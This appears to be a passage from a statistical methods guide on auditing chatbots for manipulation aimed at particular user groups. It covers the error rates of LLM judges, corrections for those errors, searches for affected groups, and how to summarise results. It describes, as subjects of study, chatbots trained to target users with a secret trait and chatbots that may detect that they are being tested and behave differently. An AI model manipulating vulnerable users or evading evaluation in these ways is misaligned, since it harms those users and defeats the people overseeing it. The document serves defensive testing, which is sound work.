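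Repeats can be useful, however, when the tester wants to measure something other than an average. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a measure for which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats, so some repeating is worthwhile even if new items are free. A tester who wants to know how much harm rates differ between personas likewise needs at least two runs with each persona.

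Repeats become useful again once the judge has flagged a conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test of 300 harmless conversations produces about three flags. The tester can rerun each flagged persona and opening 20 times and look for at least two more flags. At least two appear 93% of the time if the harm rate for that opening is 20%, but only 1.7% of the time if the first flag was a random mistake. The check adds about 60 runs. It fails if the judge consistently misreads how a particular persona writes.

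## Errors made by the judge that labels conversations

Rerunning flagged conversations can't recover manipulation that the judge never flagged, so a tester needs to know the judge's *sensitivity* and *false-positive rate*. Sensitivity, s, is the share of manipulative conversations it flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations it flags. In the running example, suppose s is 90%, f is 1%, and the chatbot manipulates only the affected group. The harm rate of 20% now counts conversations that contain manipulation, whether or not the judge flags them.

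### What each error costs

To allow for cases the judge misses, the tester replaces h with s × h (here 18%) in the formulas for finding at least one case. A 95% chance of finding one then requires 831 random users instead of 748, or 16 personas from the affected group instead of 14. These numbers hold only if someone reads the flagged conversations and discards those flagged by mistake.

False positives create a background that the real cases have to exceed. If r is the true share of manipulative conversations, the judge flags a share

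q = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Among random users, r is 0.4%, so q is 0.36% + 0.996%, or about 1.36%, and only 27% of the flags are correct. Inside the affected group, r is 20%, so q is 18% + 0.8%, or 18.8%, and 96% of the flags are correct. The share of flags that are correct is s × r / q. Epidemiologists call it the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* derives it the same way for medical tests.

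A tester can remove this background by reading the 11 or so flagged conversations from the 831 random users. If the tester instead compares the raw flag rates of two chatbots, the difference to detect is (s − f) × r, which takes about 14,400 users per chatbot for 80% power. The table shows how these figures change with the false-positive rate when sensitivity stays at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Real flags among random users | Real flags in affected group | Random users per chatbot for a comparison |
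|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% | 99.6% | 3,400 |
| 1% | 27% | 96% | 14,400 |
| 5% | 7% | 82% | 66,600 |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would help much less, reducing the number of users needed from 14,400 to about 11,800. Dobi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Pinterest's estimates of rule-breaking content. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. The measured rate is then 90% too high at 90% sensitivity and 50% too high at 50% sensitivity. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

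Missed cases matter more than false flags for a tester who only wants to find one case and has people read every flag, because a false flag only takes some reading time to rule out. At 50% sensitivity, the search takes 1,497 random users or 29 affected personas.

The two errors cancel when r equals f/(1 − s + f), which is 9.1% for this judge. The flag rate overstates the problem below that point and understates it above, so the random sample looks worse than it is and the affected group looks slightly better.

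*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, dealt with automatic judges that raised far too many false flags. A second language model re-examined 140,000 failures the judges had reported and could not confirm 94% of them. The team then relaxed the scoring instructions, chose a judge model for each kind of failure, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before flagging a failure. On 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that reviewers confirmed rose from 0.6% to 49%.

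The new judges also caught all 570 invented severe failures, but the team designed those to be unambiguous. Subtle manipulation is harder to catch, and some of the new instructions told the judge to pass anything that was a judgment call. Requiring runs to agree also lowers sensitivity. If each of three runs independently catches 90% of cases, all three catch the same case only 73% of the time.

### Correcting the measured rate

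A tester who knows s and f can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate. The formula for q can be rearranged as q = f + (s − f) × r. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

r = (q − f)/(s − f).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. In the running example, it turns 1.356% back into 0.356%/0.89 = 0.4%, and 18.8% inside the affected group back into 20%.

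The correction is right on average, but at low rates it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so individual estimates are noisy. In a test of 1,000 random users, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.41 percentage points, slightly more than the rate being measured. About 13% of such tests produce fewer than ten flags, which makes the estimate negative. With 500 users from the affected group, the standard error is 2.0 points on a rate of 20%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

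*Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids impossible values but biases the average upward, because overestimates are left unchanged. Over many tests of 1,000 conversations, a completely harmless chatbot would get an average corrected rate of about 0.14%.

These calculations treat s and f as known, but the tester usually has to estimate them from conversations that people have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, illustrate the uncertainty this adds with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32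 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

The running example has the same weakness. If the tester estimates f from 500 harmless conversations, the standard error of the corrected overall rate is at least 0.5 points, however many conversations the judge labels. Reducing it to 0.1 points would require people to check about 12,400 harmless conversations. If people labelled 500 random conversations and the tester ignored the judge, the standard error would be 0.28 points. When the rate is this low, the judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people should read than for estimating the rate.

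In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend that testers who use the correction run a small pilot to decide how many harmless and how many manipulative conversations people should label. In the running example, the most precise split for estimating the overall rate is about 83 harmless conversations for every manipulative one. For the rate inside the affected group, it is about four harmless conversations for every three manipulative ones. A tester who cares mainly about missed cases needs more manipulative conversations than either split provides.

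Other methods average people's labels over a random sample and use the judge's labels to make that estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with Rogan–Gladen on votes between pairs of chatbots, using people's labels for a tenth of the data. The best method gave intervals about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. But the win rates were close to 50%, so the labelled samples contained plenty of both outcomes. In the running example, a random sample of 200 conversations would contain less than one manipulative conversation on average.

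Judge errors also affect tests that certify a chatbot as safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) translates the permitted harm rate into a flag rate, using the formula for q, and then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about the judge and the sample. Suppose the judge caught 90 of 100 manipulative conversations and wrongly flagged one of 100 harmless ones, and the tester then runs 1,000 conversations with the affected group. To certify a harm rate below 20% at the 5% level, the flag rate has to be below 16.2%, which is the translated limit of 18.8% minus the margin. For an overall limit of 0.4%, tested on 1,000 random users, the margin is larger than the translated limit, so even a chatbot with no flags would fail.

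If the judge flags nothing, the correction is useless, because with q at zero it gives zero or a negative number however many cases the judge missed. A test with no flags only limits s × r, where s is the judge's sensitivity. After 748 conversations with no flags, the upper bound on r is 0.44% if sensitivity is 90% and 1.8% if it is 22%. If nobody has measured sensitivity, there is no bound. Having no flags can also mean that something is broken, because a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would almost always flag a few of 748 harmless conversations.

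### A judge that caught one defect in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that an automatic judge missed most of the problems in a commercial assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of simulated conversations, human review found nine recurring problems, and the judge caught two of them, or 22% (95% interval: 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the judge passed every conversation, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Their rough estimate of the share of problems the judge caught across batches is 18%.

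At 22% sensitivity, a tester would need 67 personas from the affected group instead of 14, or about 3,400 random users. The 22% describes the whole checking system, and most of the misses occurred after the language model had flagged the problem. The model could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The final verdict did not use those scores, and changed to "fail" only if the assistant crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In 220 conversations, the model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and 113 of those were filed under brand voice. None of the 125 notes led to a "fail" verdict.

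A tester can prevent this kind of loss by giving the judge an explicit category for manipulation and checking whether the whole system flags a few conversations known to be manipulative.

A better scoring form wouldn't fix every error. The check was worst at problems that depend on several messages, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy after putting milk drinks in the cart. Manipulation often depends on several messages too. For example, suggesting a glass of wine is harmless unless the user said nine messages earlier that he was trying to stop drinking. So the judge has to read the whole conversation, but many of MagicSchool's judges read only a single reply.

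The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because Zhang and colleagues studied one assistant and their simulated conversations included many of the situations that the check handled worst. The human labels were also incomplete. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on only eight. Because people miss some defects, comparing a judge with a single reviewer can make the judge look better than it is.

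### How much depends on which judge

Messing measured how much the choice of judge affects a safety score. Three language models judged 141 answers by four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, under several wordings of the instructions. About 94% of the answers were safe, and disagreement was concentrated in the rest.

Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score. A further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions. Together these three sources made up 73% of the variance, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

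Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by another 5%. The 43.8% figure is rough because three judges are few for estimating how much judges in general differ. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

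Judges can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct. Averaging their labels can also hide rare manipulation that only one of them noticed. When people will read every flagged conversation, it is better to flag a conversation if any judge does. With two judges whose errors are independent, this raises sensitivity from 90% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to about 2%. Using two runs of the same model would raise sensitivity less because their errors overlap.

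### What the judge knows about the user

Even a careful judge may rate a reply differently depending on whether it knows who the user is. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (*Safe for Whom?*, 2025) tested this with advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to produce questions that anyone might ask, six for each of four themes in both fields. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without any information about the user.

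For each theme, people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The high-vulnerability clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles per level and theme. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the answers once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

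The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable client. This was true for all three chatbots and in both fields. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about one point for the health answers and hardly changed for the financial answers. For clients of low vulnerability, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

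In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. They ordered the facts by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely users said they were to mention them. The order made no significant difference, partly because the two lists were similar. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the scores given without the profile.

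The researchers called the study exploratory. They used only one judge model and did not check its ratings against those of human experts, so nobody knows whether 5 or 3 is more accurate. They warned that the exact scores depend on their instructions and scale. The three clients at each level do not represent real users, and each conversation had a single question and answer.

The drop from 5 to 3 in the first experiment can't be evidence of targeting, because the chatbots knew nothing about the clients and could not have treated them differently. It may show that generic advice is dangerous for some people, which matters but isn't manipulation. It may also show that a language model marks down almost any answer once it has read that the user is poor, ill and alone.

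A judge that reads the personas' profiles could produce a false finding. Suppose a harmless chatbot talks to 500 vulnerable personas and 500 others, and reading the profiles raises the judge's false-positive rate for the vulnerable group from 1% to 5%, while the rate for the others stays at 1%. The judge would flag about 25 conversations in the vulnerable group and five in the other. Its errors would account for all of this highly significant difference (p < 0.001).

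Hiding the user's profile from the judge could make manipulation harder to detect, because the chatbot may be exploiting something in the profile. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge everything the chatbot saw, including any stored notes about the user, but not the tester's label for the group. The tester can also take a sample of harmless conversations with ordinary users and attach profiles of vulnerable users to them, choosing conversations whose replies would be sound advice for either kind of user. If the judge flags more of these conversations with the new profiles than with the original ones, the profiles are causing false positives.

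### Checking the judge

People can check the judge without reading every conversation. Suppose a tester runs 500 personas from the affected group and 500 others, and uses the judge from the running example to label the conversations. In the affected group, the judge flags 94 conversations, 90 of which are manipulative, and misses ten other manipulative ones. Among the others, it flags five conversations, none of which are manipulative.

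First, people read all 99 flagged conversations and remove the false positives. They then read a random sample of unflagged conversations from each group, say 100 from each. The affected group has 406 unflagged conversations, so each missed case found in its sample represents about four in the group. If the reviewers find two, they estimate eight missed cases. Adding these to the 90 confirmed cases gives 98, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 90/98, or 92%, and the group's estimated harm rate is 98/500, or 19.6%. This estimate doesn't need a Rogan–Gladen correction because the reviewers have measured both kinds of error in the test itself.

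The sample has to be random. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation sample in the same way as the main sample, because examples chosen for convenience may be easier or harder to label than the content they are measuring. Even a random sample of 100 unflagged conversations from the affected group has a 6% chance of including none of the ten missed cases. Among the other personas, finding no missed cases in 100 of the 495 unflagged conversations is still consistent with up to 13 missed cases, or 2.6% of that group's conversations.

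Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together, without the judge's label or the name of the group, so that neither influences them. More than one reviewer should read each conversation. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about three percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and raised fewer false alarms.

The tester should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each group. Lee and colleagues show that one set of rates works for different collections of conversations if the judge's errors depend only on whether a conversation is actually good or bad. The profile-reading judge just described does not meet that condition. If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 1% for everyone, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a manipulation rate of 4.5% for the vulnerable group, even though the true rate is zero.

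Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two chatbots on questions from a knowledge test. On the biology questions, one judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers differed by 38 percentage points for one chatbot and only 9 for the other. In the worst case, a correction that used the same error rates for both chatbots ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

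Measured error rates also apply only to the version of the judge that was tested. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, although the products had not become less accurate. A tester should therefore keep the human-labelled conversations and rerun the judge on them whenever its model or instructions change.

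## Searching for an affected group that nobody has named

Setting quotas for at-risk users requires guessing who is at risk. Nobody would have set a quota for people who like red, the group that one of Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to target. A large enough random sample would include such people, but that sample would require many conversations, and a single case of manipulation isn't enough to identify the group the chatbot targets.

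Suppose a tester builds personas from 40 yes-or-no traits, such as being in debt or recently bereaved, and each persona has a 10% chance of having each trait, independently of the others. The chatbot manipulates only personas who are both in debt and recently bereaved. They make up 1% of all personas, half the share in the running example. The judge flags 20% of conversations with this group and 1% of all others. A random sample therefore needs 1,497 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one flagged conversation with this group.

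### Testing 780 pairs at once

The 40 traits form 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs. If the tester compares each pair's flag rate with everyone else's at the usual 5% level, a harmless chatbot can produce about 39 significant differences by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. A difference then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/780, or 0.000064, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. In the formula for comparing two rates, the 1.96 becomes 4.00, which raises the sample needed for 80% power from 37 to 111 conversations per arm.

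The rarity of any given pair of traits raises the number of personas needed even more. Among 1,500 random personas, only about 15 are both in debt and bereaved. If the tester treats any pair with at least two flags as suspicious, this pair has an 80% chance of qualifying, but a harmless chatbot would also produce about eight suspicious pairs. The Bonferroni threshold requires five flags, and the tester needs about 3,400 personas for an 80% chance of reaching it.

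A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the r-th smallest with q × r/780, where q is the share the tester will tolerate. It reports every pair up to the last one that passes. With q at 10%, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.000128 or less, which is hardly easier to reach than the Bonferroni threshold. If ten pairs have low p-values, the tenth smallest needs to be only 0.00128 or less, and the sample per comparison roughly doubles instead of tripling. The procedure therefore helps most when a chatbot targets many groups.

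MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* notes that a correction lowers the chance of detecting any particular effect, but that this chance is only one definition of power. A tester who only wants to know whether the chatbot targets anybody can use the chance of detecting at least one effect instead. If the chatbot targets five pairs and the test has an independent 60% chance of detecting each, that chance is 99%.

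### Harm that appears only in a combination

Testing the traits one at a time requires correcting for only 40 comparisons, but it dilutes the effect. Only a tenth of the personas in debt are also bereaved, so the judge flags 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9% of conversations with people in debt. The difference from everyone else shrinks from 19 percentage points to 1.9. Detecting this smaller difference with 80% power takes about 7,000 random personas, twice as many as testing the pairs directly.

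An effect on people with a particular combination of attributes can vanish when each attribute is checked separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a program that approves only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the program approves half of each gender and half of each race, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a follow-up study in which common methods for making programs fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial differences between combinations.

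Language models show the same pattern, though testing one attribute at a time catches most cases. In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) changed words for race, gender or body type in test sentences and checked whether the answers of 18 models changed. In one film review, GPT-3.5's rating of the sentiment stayed the same when either "British" became "Pakistani" or "people" became "trans women", but flipped when both changed. In 16.62% of the cases where changing two attributes altered the answer, changing either one alone did not. The models were older, and a changed label is much simpler than manipulation, so this proportion may not apply to chatbot manipulation.

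If a group can share any number of traits, rather than just two, 40 traits define more than a trillion groups. Kearns and colleagues show that the number of groups alone is not a large statistical obstacle. Even a Bonferroni correction for a trillion comparisons would raise the sample needed per comparison only about ninefold. But many groups are tiny. Five given traits occur together in one persona in 100,000, so hardly any sample would include them.

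Finding the worst-treated group among so many is also computationally hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a standard learning problem, which ordinary machine-learning methods often solve well in practice. A tester can train a simple model to predict the judge's flags from the traits, then examine the groups for which the model predicts the most flags.

### Personas that cover every pair

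A tester can design the personas so that every pair of traits occurs, instead of waiting for pairs to occur by chance. Software testers do this with *covering arrays*. In a covering array for pairs of yes-or-no traits, every two traits appear in all four combinations: both present, both absent, and each without the other. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum number of personas for k traits as the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ items from n − 1 is at least k, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. The number of ways is 35 for n = 8 and 56 for n = 9, so nine personas are enough for 40 traits.

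The tester gives the first persona no traits and gives each trait to a different set of five of the other eight, so any two traits occur together in at least two personas. In software testing, one test per combination is usually enough because a bug appears every time. But if a chatbot has a harm rate of 20%, one conversation with each of two affected personas would show no manipulation 64% of the time, so each persona needs several runs.

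The table compares this design with more realistic personas, assuming that the harm rate is 20% for every persona with the targeted pair, that the judge misses nothing, and that people discard the false flags.

| Design | Traits per persona | Personas with a given pair | Conversations for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine personas, seven runs each | about 22 on average | 2 to 4 of the 9 | 63 |
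| Ten random traits each, one run | 10 | 5.8% | 259 |
| Each trait at 10%, one run | about 4 on average | 1% | 1,497 |
| 130 personas covering each pair once, 14 runs each | 4 | 1 of the 130 | 1,820 |

Almost all of the reduction in simulated users comes from putting more traits into each persona. But a persona with more than 20 traits is unrealistic. It can't plausibly reveal all of them in one conversation, and the chatbot may not react to debt and bereavement when they are mixed in with twenty other facts. One of the other traits might also suppress the manipulation. Ten traits per persona is a reasonable compromise if the chatbot sees a stored profile, and fewer may be better if the persona has to reveal everything in messages.

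Some combinations are impossible, such as being 19 and retired. Free tools such as ACTS and PICT generate covering arrays, which a tester can restrict to valid combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which nine of 34 valid test cases cover every valid pair of values.

The guarantee holds only for the traits on the list. It also depends on how the tester defines them, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes for tests of models that answer questions about images. If "money trouble" is a single trait that covers debt, job loss and gambling, the array doesn't ensure that each of these is paired with every other trait. Covering every pair of traits also doesn't ensure that every triple is covered. NIST says that one or two factors cause most software failures, but some need three or more. Nobody has shown that manipulative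 chatbots follow the same pattern. For 12 traits, the minimum rises from seven personas for pairs to 15 for triples and 24 for sets of four.

A study of average effects does not need to search for an affected group. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave personas independently drawn traits so that any change in sycophancy would reflect personalisation in general and not a particular combination of traits. This design averages away effects specific to one combination, which are the effects a search for targeting has to detect.

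### Matched personas that differ in one trait

Even when a group has a higher flag rate, the trait that defines it may not be the cause. People in debt, for example, may ask different questions. A matched test removes such differences by giving two personas the same opening message and descriptions that differ in only one trait. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used this design with 11 base personas, each with three copies that changed only location, age or gender.

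Suppose a tester runs 50 matched pairs in which one persona shows the cue and the other does not. The result might look like this:

| | Without the trait: flagged | Without the trait: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **With the trait: flagged** | 0 | 10 |
| **With the trait: not flagged** | 1 | 39 |

Only the 11 pairs with different outcomes are informative. If the trait made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen 1.2% of the time. This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. The result is significant if the tester tries only one trait, but a tester who tries all 40 needs a p-value below 0.00125, for example from a split of 14 to one. Reaching that threshold with 80% power takes about 80 pairs per trait, or 6,400 conversations for all 40.

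Matched tests with few runs can detect common differences in tone much better than rare manipulation. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and a Llama model on 30 career questions, each in eight versions that differed only in a sentence about the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged its advice significantly more for younger men. Each model gave one reply per version, so each identity received 30 replies. If a model manipulated one identity 20% of the time, about six of those replies would be manipulative. A difference of six against none for another identity has a p-value of 0.03, which would not survive a correction for even two comparisons.

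In longer conversations, the two personas soon say different things, so the trait is no longer the only reason the chatbot's replies differ. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this by keeping the conversation fixed up to a chosen point and regenerating only the chatbot's next reply, once after the user's original message and once after a calmer version. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. A tester can change a single disclosed trait in the same way.

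Matched tests that add one trait at a time can also miss combinations. Adding debt triggers the manipulation only in the one in ten personas that are already bereaved. Starting from a confirmed case is more efficient, because that persona must already have the full combination. If it has ten traits, the tester can make ten copies that each lack a different one, then run the original and each copy 30 times. The original should produce about six flags, while the copies without debt or without bereavement should rarely produce more than one. A tester who treats a trait as necessary when the copy without it produces at most one flag would classify all ten traits correctly about 85% of the time. This takes 330 conversations and avoids a search through 780 pairs of traits.

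### A discovery half and a confirmation half

Without a confirmed case to start from, the tester can use part of the budget to find suspicious groups and the rest to check them. The check needs new conversations because picking the highest flag rates among 780 pairs favors pairs that were flagged more often by chance, so the top pair's true rate is probably lower than its measured rate.

In the example with 3,400 random personas, the tester could start with half as many and send every pair of traits with at least two flags to a second stage. About 17 pairs would qualify on average: nine by chance, seven because they share a trait with the targeted pair, and usually the targeted pair itself. The second stage then has to correct for only 17 comparisons. The tester can also write new personas with each pair instead of waiting for it to turn up in another random sample. If the tester writes 28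 new personas per pair and requires three flags, the two stages together have the same 80% power as the single large sample but take about 2,200 conversations instead of 3,400.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a version of this approach, called JANUS, on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5. An auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. On the discovery half of the questions, JANUS calculates how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It also creates *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions to break any real link with the errors. JANUS uses the number of decoys with large differences to estimate how many real properties would have such differences by chance. It selects the properties whose differences reach a threshold, using the lowest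 threshold at which this estimate is at most 10% of the number selected. On the other half of the questions, a selected property must show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction.

In a set of 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, five of them related to a difficulty that the researchers had built in. The model's error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

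To test how reliable such results are, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern reported from the shuffled data was false. They also simulated data with one real pattern. The false-report columns below give the chance of confirming at least one false pattern.

| Questions | Sample | Properties | False report with decoys | False report with Benjamini–Hochberg | Power for a real 15-point difference |
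|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The difference had to be 36 to 37 points in the first two cases, and 46 to 47 in the third, to reach about 80% power. The decoys had no advantage over the standard method, which selected the same six properties on the table questions when it used the same 10% limit. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the false reports on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%, but that was still more than with Benjamini–Hochberg. A tester is therefore better off using the standard method and then checking the results on new data.

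The check itself was valuable. In one analysis of LongBench v2, the difference for one property fell from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 points in the other half. But the ten-point minimum would be a mistake in a search for targeted manipulation, because the 1.9-point difference between people in debt and everyone else would fall below it however large the sample. The simulated properties also applied to half of all questions, whereas a group of 1% would have only one or two members in samples of this size.

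### Search that follows the results

In a directed search, each reply guides what to try next. For example, if the chatbot flatters a lonely persona, a language model might write several lonelier ones. This can find manipulation much faster than random sampling, and one confirmed case proves that the behaviour exists.

The share of manipulative conversations in the search is a poor guide to how common manipulation is in ordinary use. Once the search has found personas who are both in debt and bereaved, it can concentrate on them, and about 20% of its conversations will then contain manipulation, whether the group makes up 1% of users or one in a million. To estimate the rate in a population of interest, the tester has to weight the results, which requires knowing how likely each persona was to come up in the search and in that population.

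Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a directed search called RareTrap that keeps track of these probabilities. It first fixes a rule that turns random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives every prompt a known probability. In its full form, it works as follows:

1. It sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies.
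2. It makes random changes to these prompts and accepts a change only if the reply stays at least that severe, until it again has 1,000 results.
3. It repeats the selection, and each round multiplies the probability by 0.1.

The researchers used RareTrap to find prompts that made models write extremely long or repetitive replies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three rounds of selection produced a set of prompts for which about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a random prompt getting a reply that long was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%. The search took 3,700 replies, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one that long.

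The 0.034% applies only to prompts generated by that rule. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Testing for manipulation would require a similar rule for generating realistic personas and a graded measure of severity, because the search depends on identifying which replies come closer to manipulation. Reply length is already a graded measure, unlike the verdict of a judge that only answers yes or no.

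Cases from a directed search may also be unusual examples of the behaviour. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether search methods find the same kinds of cases as ordinary sampling, in the same proportions. They collected a billion replies from a small model and chose 21 tasks in which a behaviour, such as profanity, occurred at a rate between one reply in 100,000 and one in ten. No method closely matched the results of ordinary sampling with few model calls. Methods based on special instructions stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour caught up with those methods only after about a million calls, because the examples first had to be found by ordinary sampling.

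The methods did worse on two behaviours that a language model had to judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, although both were more common than the rarest of the 21 behaviours. An explicit instruction to encourage suicide produced it in fewer than 10% of replies. A directed search can therefore find a case, but that case may not be typical of how the chatbot manipulates real users.

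A failed search is even easier to misread. Each message depends on earlier replies, so the whole search is one trial, like the adaptive campaign that Kaur describes. If a search sends 5,000 messages and finds nothing, the rule of three therefore can't be used to limit the rate to 0.06%. A search that starts with wealthy, confident personas may use all its messages on small variations of them. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

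Kaur also recommends running the search on a *positive control*, a model known to have the behaviour, to measure how often the search succeeds. A tester could train a small chatbot to target a secret trait, as Williams and colleagues did with favourite colours, and see whether the search finds it. If it never does, its failure on another chatbot isn't evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the search succeeds in 60% of independent runs on the control, three runs would all fail only 6.4% of the time, so three failures on the chatbot under test are reasonable evidence that it doesn't have a similar weakness.

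The search must also rarely succeed against harmless chatbots. Kaur's campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so at those rates one failure multiplies the odds that a chatbot is harmless by nine. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of harmless chatbots, perhaps because it provokes replies that the judge mistakes for manipulation, five independent failures multiply the odds by only 7.6. Even when the success rates are measured well, the search can mislead if the chatbot recognises that it is being tested and the control does not, because the search is then less likely to succeed against the chatbot than against the control.

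## Reporting averages, worst groups and tail measures

A test produces a rate of manipulative conversations for each persona or group, and the tester has to summarize these rates in a few numbers. The choice of numbers can hide a problem that the test found, or make one appear to exist when it doesn't.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and the tester knows exactly what percentage of each user's conversations contain manipulation. The rate is 1% for 98 users and 20% for the other two. The table compares this chatbot with one that treats all users alike and one that manipulates the two users in every conversation.

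| Summary | Everyone at 1% | Two users at 20% | Two users at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1.38% | 2.98% |
| 95th-percentile user | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% | 1% | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| Average over the worst 2% | 1% | 20% | 100% |

If the tester sorts 100 users from best to worst treated, the 95th-percentile user is the one in position 95. That user's figure doesn't depend on how the last five are treated, so it misses any affected group smaller than 5%. The 99th percentile would be 20% here, but it would miss an affected group of 0.5%. The average over the worst 5% includes all five users, so it rises to (2 × 20% + 3 × 1%)/5 = 8.6%, even though three of them are ordinary users at 1%.

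Bank regulators faced the same choice when measuring rare, large losses. The Basel Committee (2012), which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall. Value-at-risk is a percentile of a bank's losses, and expected shortfall is the average loss beyond that percentile.

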